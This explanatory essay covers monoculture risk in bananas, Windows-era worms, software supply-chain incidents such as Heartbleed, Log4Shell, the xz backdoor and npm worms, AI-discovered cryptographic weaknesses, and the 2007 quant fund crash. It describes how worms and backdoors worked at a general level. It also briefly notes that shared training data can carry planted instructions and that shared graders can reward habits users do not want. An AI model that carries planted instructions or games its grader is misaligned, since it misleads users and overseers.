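Gros Michel is no longer the standard export banana, but Dita and colleagues report that farmers still grow and sell it, often on clean land. In Colombia, some farmers grow it for two crop cycles and then move production before the fungus builds up in the soil.

About 85% of the world's bananas go to local markets, according to Ordonez and colleagues. Even among Cavendish bananas, local consumption is more than twice exports by Ploetz's figures. TR4 endangers these local supplies too, because it attacks types that provide more than 80% of the world's bananas, including the plantains that feed some 400 million people. Many poor farmers have fewer resources than export companies to detect the disease or move to clean land.

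Predictions of an early end to the banana have so far proved wrong. In 2005, Popular Science's *Can this fruit be saved?* called the loss of Gros Michel a "banana apocalypse", and Ploetz criticised it and several other articles that year for exaggerating the threat. The world exported 25 million tonnes of bananas in 2025, and Cavendish still makes up about 99% of the trade. Stedman told Gutiérrez that TR4 could wipe out Cavendish in the next decade or take another hundred years.

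TR4's slow spread offers only limited reassurance. Gros Michel was still the main export banana in 1950, sixty years after growers first saw the disease in Central America. TR4 has been killing Cavendish for a little under sixty years, and it reached South America only in 2019.

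## Did the dominance of Windows cause the worm outbreaks of the early 2000s?

Between 2001 and 2004, a series of computer worms each infected thousands to millions of machines, most of them running Microsoft software. Several prominent security experts blamed Microsoft's near-monopoly. Its dominance made some of the outbreaks larger but does not fully explain them. Two of the most disruptive worms attacked server programs that were far less common than Windows, and another infected nearly all the exposed machines running a niche product in about 45 minutes.

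### How a scanning worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone opening a file. It gets in through a flaw in software that accepts messages from the network. Often the flaw is a buffer overflow, in which the software sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a message but doesn't check the message's length, so an overlong message spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker can write the message so that the computer runs part of it as instructions.

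Most of the worms of this period spread by scanning. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and attacked them one after another. Addresses were 32-bit numbers, so there were about 4.3 billion of them. Nearly every attempt reached an unused address or a computer without the flaw the worm exploited.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this process with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. If i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

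di/dt = K i(1 − i).

K is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. If each infected machine probes s addresses a second and N machines are vulnerable, K is sN/2^32 per second. The factor (1 − i) accounts for the growing share of probes that reach machines that already have the worm. The number of infected machines at first doubles every (ln 2)/K seconds, then levels off as the worm runs out of new victims.

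The Slammer worm of January 2003 is a good test of the model. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second early in the outbreak, and counted about 75,000 infected machines. These figures give K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32, or about 0.07 per second, and a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The count of 75,000 infected machines was a minimum, and a vulnerable population of about 88,000 would give 8.5 seconds.

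The model also shows what would have happened if fewer machines had run the flawed software. The table assumes that the worm starts on one machine and that network congestion doesn't slow it down.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 7,500 | 99 seconds | 27 minutes |

Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves the number of victims. Infections also take twice as long to double, but an outbreak that takes six minutes is still over before anyone can respond.

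A worm dies out if people disconnect infected machines before they infect an average of one other machine each, which is easier when fewer machines are vulnerable. A machine infected with Slammer sent over 14 million probes in an hour, so disconnecting each infected machine after an hour would have stopped the outbreak only if fewer than about 300 machines on the internet had the flaw. The Code Red worm of 2001 was much slower. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server initially found about 1.8 others an hour, so halving the number of vulnerable servers would have been enough to stop it with the same one-hour response. Nobody responded that fast in 2001, but the comparison shows that reducing a product's market share does more against slow worms than fast ones.

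### Code Red, Slammer and Blaster

In each of the best-known outbreaks, the software's maker had already released a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw.

| Worm | Software attacked | Machines infected | Time since patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Microsoft's web server | 359,000 | 23 days |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Microsoft's database server | At least 75,000 | 6 months |
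| Blaster, August 2003 | Windows | 100,000 to several million | 26 days |
| Witty, March 2004 | Firewalls from Internet Security Systems | About 12,000 | 1 day |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows file sharing | Over 200,000 | 2 months |

The first version of Code Red, which appeared on July 12, started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine, so all its copies tried the same addresses and it spread slowly. A week later someone released a version that fixed this mistake. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that this second version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Both versions attacked the same flaw in almost the same population of servers, so the second spread much faster because it was better written.

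Code Red went dormant and then resumed spreading on August 1. Staniford and colleagues found that each infected server initially infected about 0.7 others an hour, down from 1.8 in July, though the worm still reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. They inferred from the slower spread that owners had patched slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers. A survey by Moore and colleagues suggests less progress, with only 32% of the machines infected in July patched before the August outbreak, despite heavy news coverage. That share rose to 64% once the worm returned.

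Slammer spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red because of the kind of flaw it attacked. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which could infect a machine by itself. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, but Slammer could send packets as fast as the network would carry them. It infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion but came too late to prevent infections.

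Slammer did its harm through the volume of traffic it generated, which cut off whole sites and crashed network equipment, though it carried no instructions to damage its victims. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington could not use their data-entry terminals. Code Red's probes also crashed some routers and printers that it could not infect. Organisations that avoided Microsoft software could still be harmed by worms that spread among its users.

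Blaster is a better example of a failure caused by the dominance of Windows, because it attacked a component of the operating system, in several versions used in homes and offices. Monitors on unused parts of the internet counted about 100,000 infected machines in the first week. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in a computing magazine, reports more than 1.4 million in less than a month, and Microsoft said its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. The monitors detected only machines whose probes reached the open internet, which may explain part of the gap. Nineteen research universities surveyed afterwards spent an average of about $300,000 each on recovery from Blaster and its variants.

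### The case against Microsoft's monopoly

In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a threat to society (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They began with contagion between machines, which they called cascade failure. Spare machines are no protection if they share the flaw, they argued, so organisations should use more than one kind of system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

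Geer and colleagues thought the market would not correct the problem because Microsoft had locked its customers in. At the time, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. Microsoft tied its Office programs closely to Windows and did not publish the details rivals needed to make compatible products. Anyone who left Windows would also have had trouble exchanging documents with the people who stayed.

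Their third argument was about complexity. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competitors' systems. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code and that flaws grow with complexity, which implied that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from a leading computer-security response team concerned Linux or other open-source software. Neither figure settles whether Windows was less secure, because the first came from a rule of thumb and the number of advisories is a poor measure of how serious each flaw was or how many machines it exposed.

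Geer and colleagues also explained why patches did not solve the problem. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, and each could introduce new faults. Home users often lacked the skill or interest to install them, while operators of critical systems could not risk installing them untested. Old flaws therefore stayed open on many machines, as they had when Slammer spread.

The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" called for governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer its main programs on other operating systems. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or critical industry, which it said would "moot monoculture risk". The worm model supports a weaker conclusion, that a 50% cap would leave half the machines uninfected and available for essential work. The cap would barely delay a worm like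 Slammer, and congestion could still disrupt the uninfected half.

The report was controversial partly because its publisher, a computer-industry trade association, had long campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake. According to the digital-rights group EDRi, the company said he had published the report without its approval.

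### Was market share the cause?

Dave Aucsmith, a Microsoft security executive, argued in a published reply that diversity costs money, because each additional operating system needs its own applications and maintenance. Airlines standardise their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could then ground every plane. This is a reason to tolerate uniformity, but it is consistent with the claim that uniformity makes outbreaks worse.

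Aucsmith also pointed out that computers with the same operating system often have different defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that organisations with firewalls on individual machines, as well as at the edge of their networks, had suffered relatively little from Blaster. Those that had installed the patch were safe too. Blaster therefore threatened only Windows computers that were unpatched and that strangers could reach over the network. Similarly, the toxin in the 1970 blight had harmed only corn with T cytoplasm.

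Other critics argued that popular software did not always attract successful worms. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) noted that the Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's, and that the internet programs BIND and sendmail were more widespread than anything Microsoft made. Yet none of the three had suffered a comparable worm. The critic blamed shoddy Microsoft code and attackers' dislike of the company. *Diversity as defense* (sgorman1, 2004), a mailing-list post by a network researcher, put Microsoft's share of internet servers at only 23 to 24% when Code Red struck. If that figure is right, Microsoft's share was already well below the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed, and the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of its servers.

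Worms also attacked software that Microsoft did not make, which complicates the comparison. The first worm to cause widespread damage, released by Robert Morris in 1988, brought down Sun and VAX machines. In early 2001 a worm called Ramen infected Red Hat Linux systems, and another called Lion exploited a flaw in BIND. Moore, Shannon and claffy describe the spread of these two as limited. Microsoft software was therefore not a typical target, though it was not the only possible one. The record does not show how much of the difference between it and other software came from its flaws, its users, or the skill and motives of the worms' writers.

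Windows may still have contributed to Code Red indirectly. Moore and colleagues noticed that the number of infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, although companies do not usually switch off their web servers at night. They suspected that many victims were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. If so, part of the damage came from Microsoft's habit of installing or switching on software people had not asked for. A vendor that dominates the desktop can spread a flaw widely this way, even if few people choose the product that contains it.

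Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted several of the criticisms. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different configurations and defences. He also argued that one system configured by experts is safer than two that their administrators understand less well. Using two systems instead of one adds little variety compared with the genetic variety of a natural population.

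Schneier also argued that a mixed network is less secure because an attacker can get in through whichever system is weakest. This is true if the aim is to keep every intruder out, for example to protect a secret stored on all the machines. It is less relevant if the aim is to keep some machines working through an outbreak, which was the main concern of the 2003 report. A company with two operating systems may suffer more break-ins and still be less likely to lose all its machines at once.

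### A worm that attacked a niche product

The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, a much smaller company than Microsoft. Only about 12,000 vulnerable machines were reachable on the internet, or roughly one in every 360,000 addresses. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that the number of active infections levelled off after about 45 minutes and concluded that the worm had reached almost all the vulnerable machines. After infecting a machine, the worm wrote junk to random parts of the hard drive until the machine crashed.

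The logistic model gives a similar time. At the outbreak's peak, an average infected machine sent 970 packets a second, which implies a doubling time of a little over four minutes. Starting from the 160 infections that Shannon and Moore saw in the first 30 seconds, the worm would need about 40 minutes to infect 90% of its targets. From a single machine it would need about 70 minutes, so the small population would not have been safe even without the head start.

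Shannon and Moore thought that Witty's author had prepared a list of victims or had already broken into some machines. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes this. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected traffic sent to large blocks of addresses, so a packet sent to any address in a block could infect the sensor. In that case Witty could reach its victims through many more than 12,000 addresses, and an ordinary program with equally few users would be harder to infect. *Witty once more* (Mikko, 2004), a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, suggested that the estimate of 12,000 victims was too low because some machines crashed before anyone could count them and others sat behind further firewalls.

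Even with these qualifications, Witty is strong evidence that a small market share does not make software safe. It also weakens the argument that careful users can rely on patches, because its victims had bought security software and had only one day to install the update. But a product's market share does limit how many machines one worm can infect, and Witty infected far fewer than Code Red.

### Why did such worms become rarer?

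Large worm outbreaks became less common after 2004, although Windows remained dominant. In August of that year, Microsoft released a major update to Windows XP that turned on an improved firewall by default. A firewall that blocks uninvited traffic protects a machine from a scanning worm even if the machine still has the flaw the worm exploits, so the number of machines a worm can infect can fall without anyone changing operating systems. More customers also began to install patches automatically, and later versions of Windows randomised where programs sit in memory, which made many attacks less reliable.

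Microsoft credited these changes. The company's Debby Fry Wilson said that 200 million customers were installing patches automatically (Naraine 2005, *Sasser*). Recovery from the Sasser worm in May 2004 had taken five days, compared with 38 for Blaster. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that Microsoft found few Blaster or Sasser infections on machines with the XP update. That update also patched the flaws that both worms used, so the low infection rate does not show how well the firewall would have worked by itself.

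Marc Maiffret, whose company had discovered the flaws behind Code Red and Witty, told Naraine that the lull had nothing to do with Microsoft. He thought that people who could write a big worm had lost interest because outbreaks prompted everyone to install patches, which closed the holes that attackers wanted to use quietly. The two explanations could both be true, and the decline in worms is not evidence of which mattered more. Either way, the outbreaks declined without the diversity of operating systems that Geer and colleagues had called for.

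The WannaCry worm of May 2017 showed that such outbreaks were still possible. It used an attack method developed by the US National Security Agency, which a group of hackers had leaked a month earlier. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The spread slowed sharply on the first day, after a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running. Microsoft had patched the flaw that WannaCry exploited in supported versions of Windows two months before the outbreak, and organisations that had installed the patch were protected even though they ran the same operating system as the victims.

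## How can one small piece of software put unrelated systems at risk?

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They build on libraries, ready-made code for common jobs such as compressing files or encrypting a connection. Many popular libraries are free, and volunteers maintain some of the most important ones. Competing companies often use the same libraries, so a single flaw in one library can expose all their products.

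The owners of those products may not know that they share anything. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program. The program's developers used a package that produces reports, and that package uses another to record errors. The hospital never chose the error recorder, and the developers may not have heard of it. Programmers call such a package an indirect dependency. American farmers were in a similar position in 1970, when hybrids from different seed companies mostly had the same Texas cytoplasm.

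### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for websites, mail servers and many other systems. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back whatever lay next to the message in the other computer's memory. That data could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

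Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues report in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014 and that the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. The OpenSSL team announced it and released a fix on April 7.

Many sites patched within hours, before anyone could measure how many had been vulnerable, so the researchers estimated a range: between 24% and about 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular. The upper limit is based on data from two days after the announcement, when 60% of these sites had the heartbeat feature and 91% of those ran on affected server programs. The lower limit counts sites on affected server programs that also offered newer encryption options, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat.

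The flaw also affected many devices that people don't think of as web servers. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 groups of vulnerable devices and programs, including printers from Dell, Lexmark, Brother and HP, firewalls from Cisco, SonicWALL and Fortinet, security cameras, and a sales system for pizza shops. A company that bought from several of these makers to avoid depending on one could still have had OpenSSL in all its equipment.

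Counting products can also overstate the danger. Codenomicon's guess that 66% of encrypted sites were vulnerable was the combined market share of two server programs, Apache and Nginx. But some of those sites ran older versions of OpenSSL that lacked the heartbeat feature. Microsoft's server program did not use OpenSSL, yet the researchers found about 200 vulnerable sites running it, because something else in front of the server handled the encryption.

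The 100 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. Among the top million, the share of encrypted sites still vulnerable fell from 11.5% to 3.1% in eight weeks, with little progress after the first two. Patching also could not secure keys that attackers might already have stolen. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Owners of "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks, did somewhat better, but *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that they had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable ones weeks later.

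### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free tool that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a new feature from a member of the public. The feature made Log4j treat certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login box. If the program logged the failed login, Log4j would contact the attacker's server, download code and run it.

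In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the flaw in Log4j. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and the flaw potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices. The Board thought a security expert could have spotted the problem in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no money for a security review.

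An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021, more than eight years after the feature was added. The volunteers worked on a fix in public view, as open-source projects usually do. On December 9, a day before they released the fix, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board suspected that someone had worked out the flaw from the unfinished fix, but could not confirm this. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

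Defenders' main difficulty was finding Log4j. Nobody had a list of its users, and ordinary scanning tools often missed copies buried inside other software. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers found more flaws in Log4j that December, so organisations that had upgraded promptly had to upgrade again.

The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. This is weak evidence that the damage was limited, because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary. The Board found that many organisations had not finished patching, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

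### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but in early 2024 someone deliberately added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to xz, a set of free tools for compressing files. The apparent target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant computers.

OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify it to report its status to systemd, which manages a computer's background services. The modified version loads a systemd library, which loads xz's compression library. The attacker could therefore reach one of the most carefully guarded programs on a server through a library that OpenSSH's developers had not chosen.

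Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained how the backdoor worked. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked this code was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, where other programmers would have been more likely to see it. Once active, the backdoor replaced the function that checks a user's key at login.

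The files came from a trusted maintainer's account. Freund thought the maintainer was probably involved, because the same person had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for errors the backdoor caused.

Freund, who was not a security researcher, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. At that point the infected versions had reached few Linux systems, mostly pre-release ones. A slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed until it was in general use. The quick discovery is little evidence of how many similar attempts succeed, since nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden.

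### A failure with no attacker

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to TechTarget, the outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. Microsoft said the effect was so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. A product's overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to the harm its failure would do.

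The computers failed together because they received the update at nearly the same time. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the machines that crashed and waited to see what happened, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Waiting is risky, however, when an update protects against an attack already under way. The Witty worm struck one day after its patch came out, so a company that took two days to release each update would have left its customers exposed.

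Recovery was slow because computers that could not start properly could not receive the correction automatically, the way they had received the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless their administrators could automate the work.

### Worms in the package registries

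Programmers download most free libraries from public registries. The largest for JavaScript is npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. In 2026 attackers repeatedly released worms that spread through these registries.

Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the usual cycle. An attacker takes over one maintainer's account and adds malicious code to a package. When other programmers install the package, the code searches their computers for the passwords and digital tokens they use to publish their own packages. It then inserts itself into those packages, and the cycle repeats without the attacker's help. Unlike the Windows worms, which had to find victims by trying random addresses, these worms spread through files that the victims request themselves, so a firewall that blocks uninvited traffic does not protect them.

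In August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop spread this way from hijacked accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Early counts of the infected packages differed. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300. The two billion monthly installs reflect the packages' normal popularity. Far fewer people would have downloaded an infected version if the registry removed those versions quickly. Still, Antipov (2026), in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, warned that the packages could have entered applications through indirect dependencies that the developers did not know about.

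In September another worm attacked npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, at the same time. Antipov (2026) reported in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that its code ran when someone used an infected package rather than when they installed it, so defences that only block suspicious installation scripts would have missed it. A company with some products in JavaScript and others in Python would have been exposed in both.

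### When the shared component is mathematics

Encryption methods are among the most widely shared software components. Two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same method, so the internet relies on a small number of standards. Heartbleed was a mistake in one library's code, so sites that used a different library were safe, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, however carefully its developers wrote the code.

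On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks. US security agencies had given a similar warning three days earlier. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

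The recommended remedy is to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has published standards for it, which Anthropic and OpenAI say do not share the newly found weaknesses. The two companies intend to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

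Even replacing the encryption quickly cannot undo all the harm. The National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. New encryption will protect later messages but not the copies adversaries already have.

The new standards could also replace one monoculture with another, as happened when Cavendish bananas replaced Gros Michel. The main standards rely on the difficulty of certain geometric problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shortly before the December announcement, Anthropic published separate research on attacking lattice cryptography. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, a type with extra regularity. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.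 It has also approved a signature method that does not use lattices and could serve as a backup.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of its models had helped to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones, unless AI defeats all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that organisations should be able to change cryptographic methods quickly, whichever one they use now.

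### What would a list of components reveal?

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. For each component, it usually gives the supplier, the version and the component that required it. An organisation with such lists for all its software could have searched them for Log4j in minutes. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended better tools for making and using these lists.

These lists would have helped less in the other cases. For Heartbleed, a list would have shown which products contained OpenSSL and whether the version was old enough to be safe. A list that included xz would not have revealed the problem before Freund discovered it, but would have helped owners find the infected versions afterwards. For CrowdStrike, a list would have shown that a company used the software, but not that every machine would receive the same update at once. Most lists include the name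 of a cryptographic library but not which of its encryption methods a product uses. The NSA now advises operators of sensitive government systems to inventory those methods too, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026).

One organisation's lists also cannot show how many others depend on the same component. Someone such as a regulator or insurer would have to combine lists from many organisations to find that out. The combined list would also help attackers choose which component to study.

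A similar list for an AI product would need different entries.

| Entry | What products with the same entry might share |
| --- | --- |
| Base model and version | Defects inherited from the model, and sudden changes when its developer updates it |
| Training data, including text from other models | False beliefs, biases and planted instructions |
| Grader | Habits that earned high scores in training but are not what users want |
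| Hosting | Outages at the same cloud company |

The base model is the foundation model that a company adapted to make its product. The grader is the program, model or group of people that scores a model's answers during training. Two developers could train separate models on different data and still give them the same fault by using the same grader. A list of only the developers would not show the shared grader.

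An AI list would be harder to interpret than a software one. Two products with the same version of OpenSSL contain the same flaw, even if only one is set up in a way that exposes it, but models trained on the same data may learn different things from it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that even sharing a foundation model did not always make outcomes more alike. The list would show which systems to test together, but testing would be needed to measure how often they fail on the same cases.

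## Why did quantitative funds lose money together in August 2007?

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable investment funds in the United States lost heavily within days, although the stock market rose about 1.5% over the week. The press reported that they had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Nearly all the worst-hit funds were quantitative, meaning they chose stocks with computer models. They kept these models secret from one another, but the models had led them to hold many of the same stocks. The most likely explanation is that one or more funds sold in a hurry, which moved prices against the rest.

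### What the funds did

The quantitative funds that lost money were hedge funds, private investment funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Most of the hardest hit were "market-neutral", meaning they tried to make money whether the stock market rose or fell. Such a fund buys some stocks, its long positions, and takes short positions in others by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. If it has $100 million in each type of position and every stock falls 10%, it loses $10 million on the long positions and gains $10 million on the short ones. It profits only if the stocks it bought do better than the ones it shorted.

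That difference is usually small, so funds enlarge it with leverage, holding positions much larger than their capital. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) measures leverage as long plus short positions divided by capital. A fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions has leverage of eight to one. A gain or loss of $2 million is 1% of its positions but 8% of its capital.

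Many funds chose stocks by ranking them on "factors", measurable traits that had been associated with higher returns in the past. Value factors favour companies whose share prices are low relative to their accounting value, earnings or cash flow. Momentum factors favour companies whose share prices or earnings have been rising. A simple factor portfolio buys the top tenth of the ranking and shorts the bottom tenth.

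### Why did they hold the same stocks?

The funds could arrive at similar strategies without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds searched the same historical data, so they tended to find the same patterns. Academics had published the best-known patterns, some in the early 1980s. Many funds also used standard risk software from the same few suppliers, which would have given them similar exposures. Most of the leading firms' founders were computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers. Similar training may have led them to similar ideas, though the paper does not test this.

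Competition then pushed the funds toward more leverage. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple "contrarian" strategy that buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into such strategies. An investor would have needed leverage of almost nine to one in 2007 to earn the return that two to one produced in 1998. Khandani and Lo describe ratios between four and ten to one as common among market-neutral funds.

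If one fund had cut its leverage while its rivals kept theirs, it would have reported lower returns than they did and risked losing its investors. Each fund therefore had a good reason to stay leveraged, just as each seed company had a good reason to adopt T cytoplasm, but the choice was dangerous when everyone made it.

The funds could lose money together even if their stocks had no hidden defect like the one in T cytoplasm. Khandani and Lo imagine that many large funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money, even though the numbers have nothing to do with the companies.

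### How one fund's sale becomes another's loss

Suppose Fund B has $100 million of capital, $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short ones. Fund A holds the same positions and suddenly needs cash. It sells the stocks it had bought, which pushes their prices down 2%, and buys back the stocks it had shorted, which pushes their prices up 2%. Fund B loses $8 million on each side, for a total of 16% of its capital.

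Fund B still has $800 million of positions but only $84 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to about 9.5 to one. To return to eight to one, it must close $128 million of positions. Its trades push prices in the same direction as Fund A's did, and a third fund that holds the same stocks now loses money.

With leverage of two to one, Fund B would have lost only $4 million and had to close $8 million of positions. Quadrupling leverage therefore makes forced sales 16 times as large, because the fund starts with more positions and must close a larger share of them. The spiral dies out if each round of sales moves prices less than the round before. Otherwise it continues until the funds have little left to sell or investors with new money start to buy.

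### From August 1 to August 10

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they used the contrarian strategy to look for signs that funds were closing large portfolios. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back after a move and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction. A fund that closes a large portfolio over several hours or days keeps pushing each stock's price in one direction, so unusual losses from the strategy suggest that a fund may be doing this.

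Khandani and Lo's first paper used daily prices. Their follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008), used records of about 805 million trades in the stocks of some 1,500 American companies. In this version, the simulated investor bought the tenth of stocks that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most, repeating this every five minutes. They also followed five factor portfolios through each day.

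The trouble seems to have started in July, when losses on American mortgages were spreading through the credit markets. Portfolios based on value factors began to lose money. In the week of July 23, trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose to a record average of 2.9 billion shares a day, compared with 1.9 billion in a more normal week a month later.

On August 1, at about 10:45 a.m., two of the value portfolios suddenly dropped while the other three factor portfolios gained a little. By 11:30 the market was back to normal. Khandani and Lo interpret this as a small unwind. A larger one began when the market opened on Monday, August 6, and lasted until about 1 p.m., with the heaviest losses among financial stocks. That day the five-minute strategy lost money across the whole set of stocks for the first time since the data began in July.

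The daily version of the strategy gave these returns for the week:

| Date | Simulated return at two to one | Simulated return at eight to one | S&P 500 index of large US companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
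| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Monday's figure is a gain, even though the trade records suggest heavy selling that morning. The first paper used only daily prices, so it dated the start of the unwind to Tuesday.

On Wednesday the losses spread to companies of every size and in every industry. The average five-minute trade lost 0.19%, compared with a gain of 0.05% a week earlier. Khandani and Lo suspect that market-makers, traders who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, had begun to withdraw. Their buying normally slows a fall. Exchanges require their official market-makers to keep trading, but by 2007 hedge funds were doing much of this work and could stop whenever they liked.

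The factor portfolios rebounded on Friday, and by the close on Monday, August 13, all five were within 2% of their value on the morning of August 8.

### How good is the evidence for an unwind?

The funds' losses, the heavy trading and the rebound are documented. The same factors also lost money in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, according to a Goldman Sachs study that Khandani and Lo cite. Nobody has publicly identified the first seller, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative".

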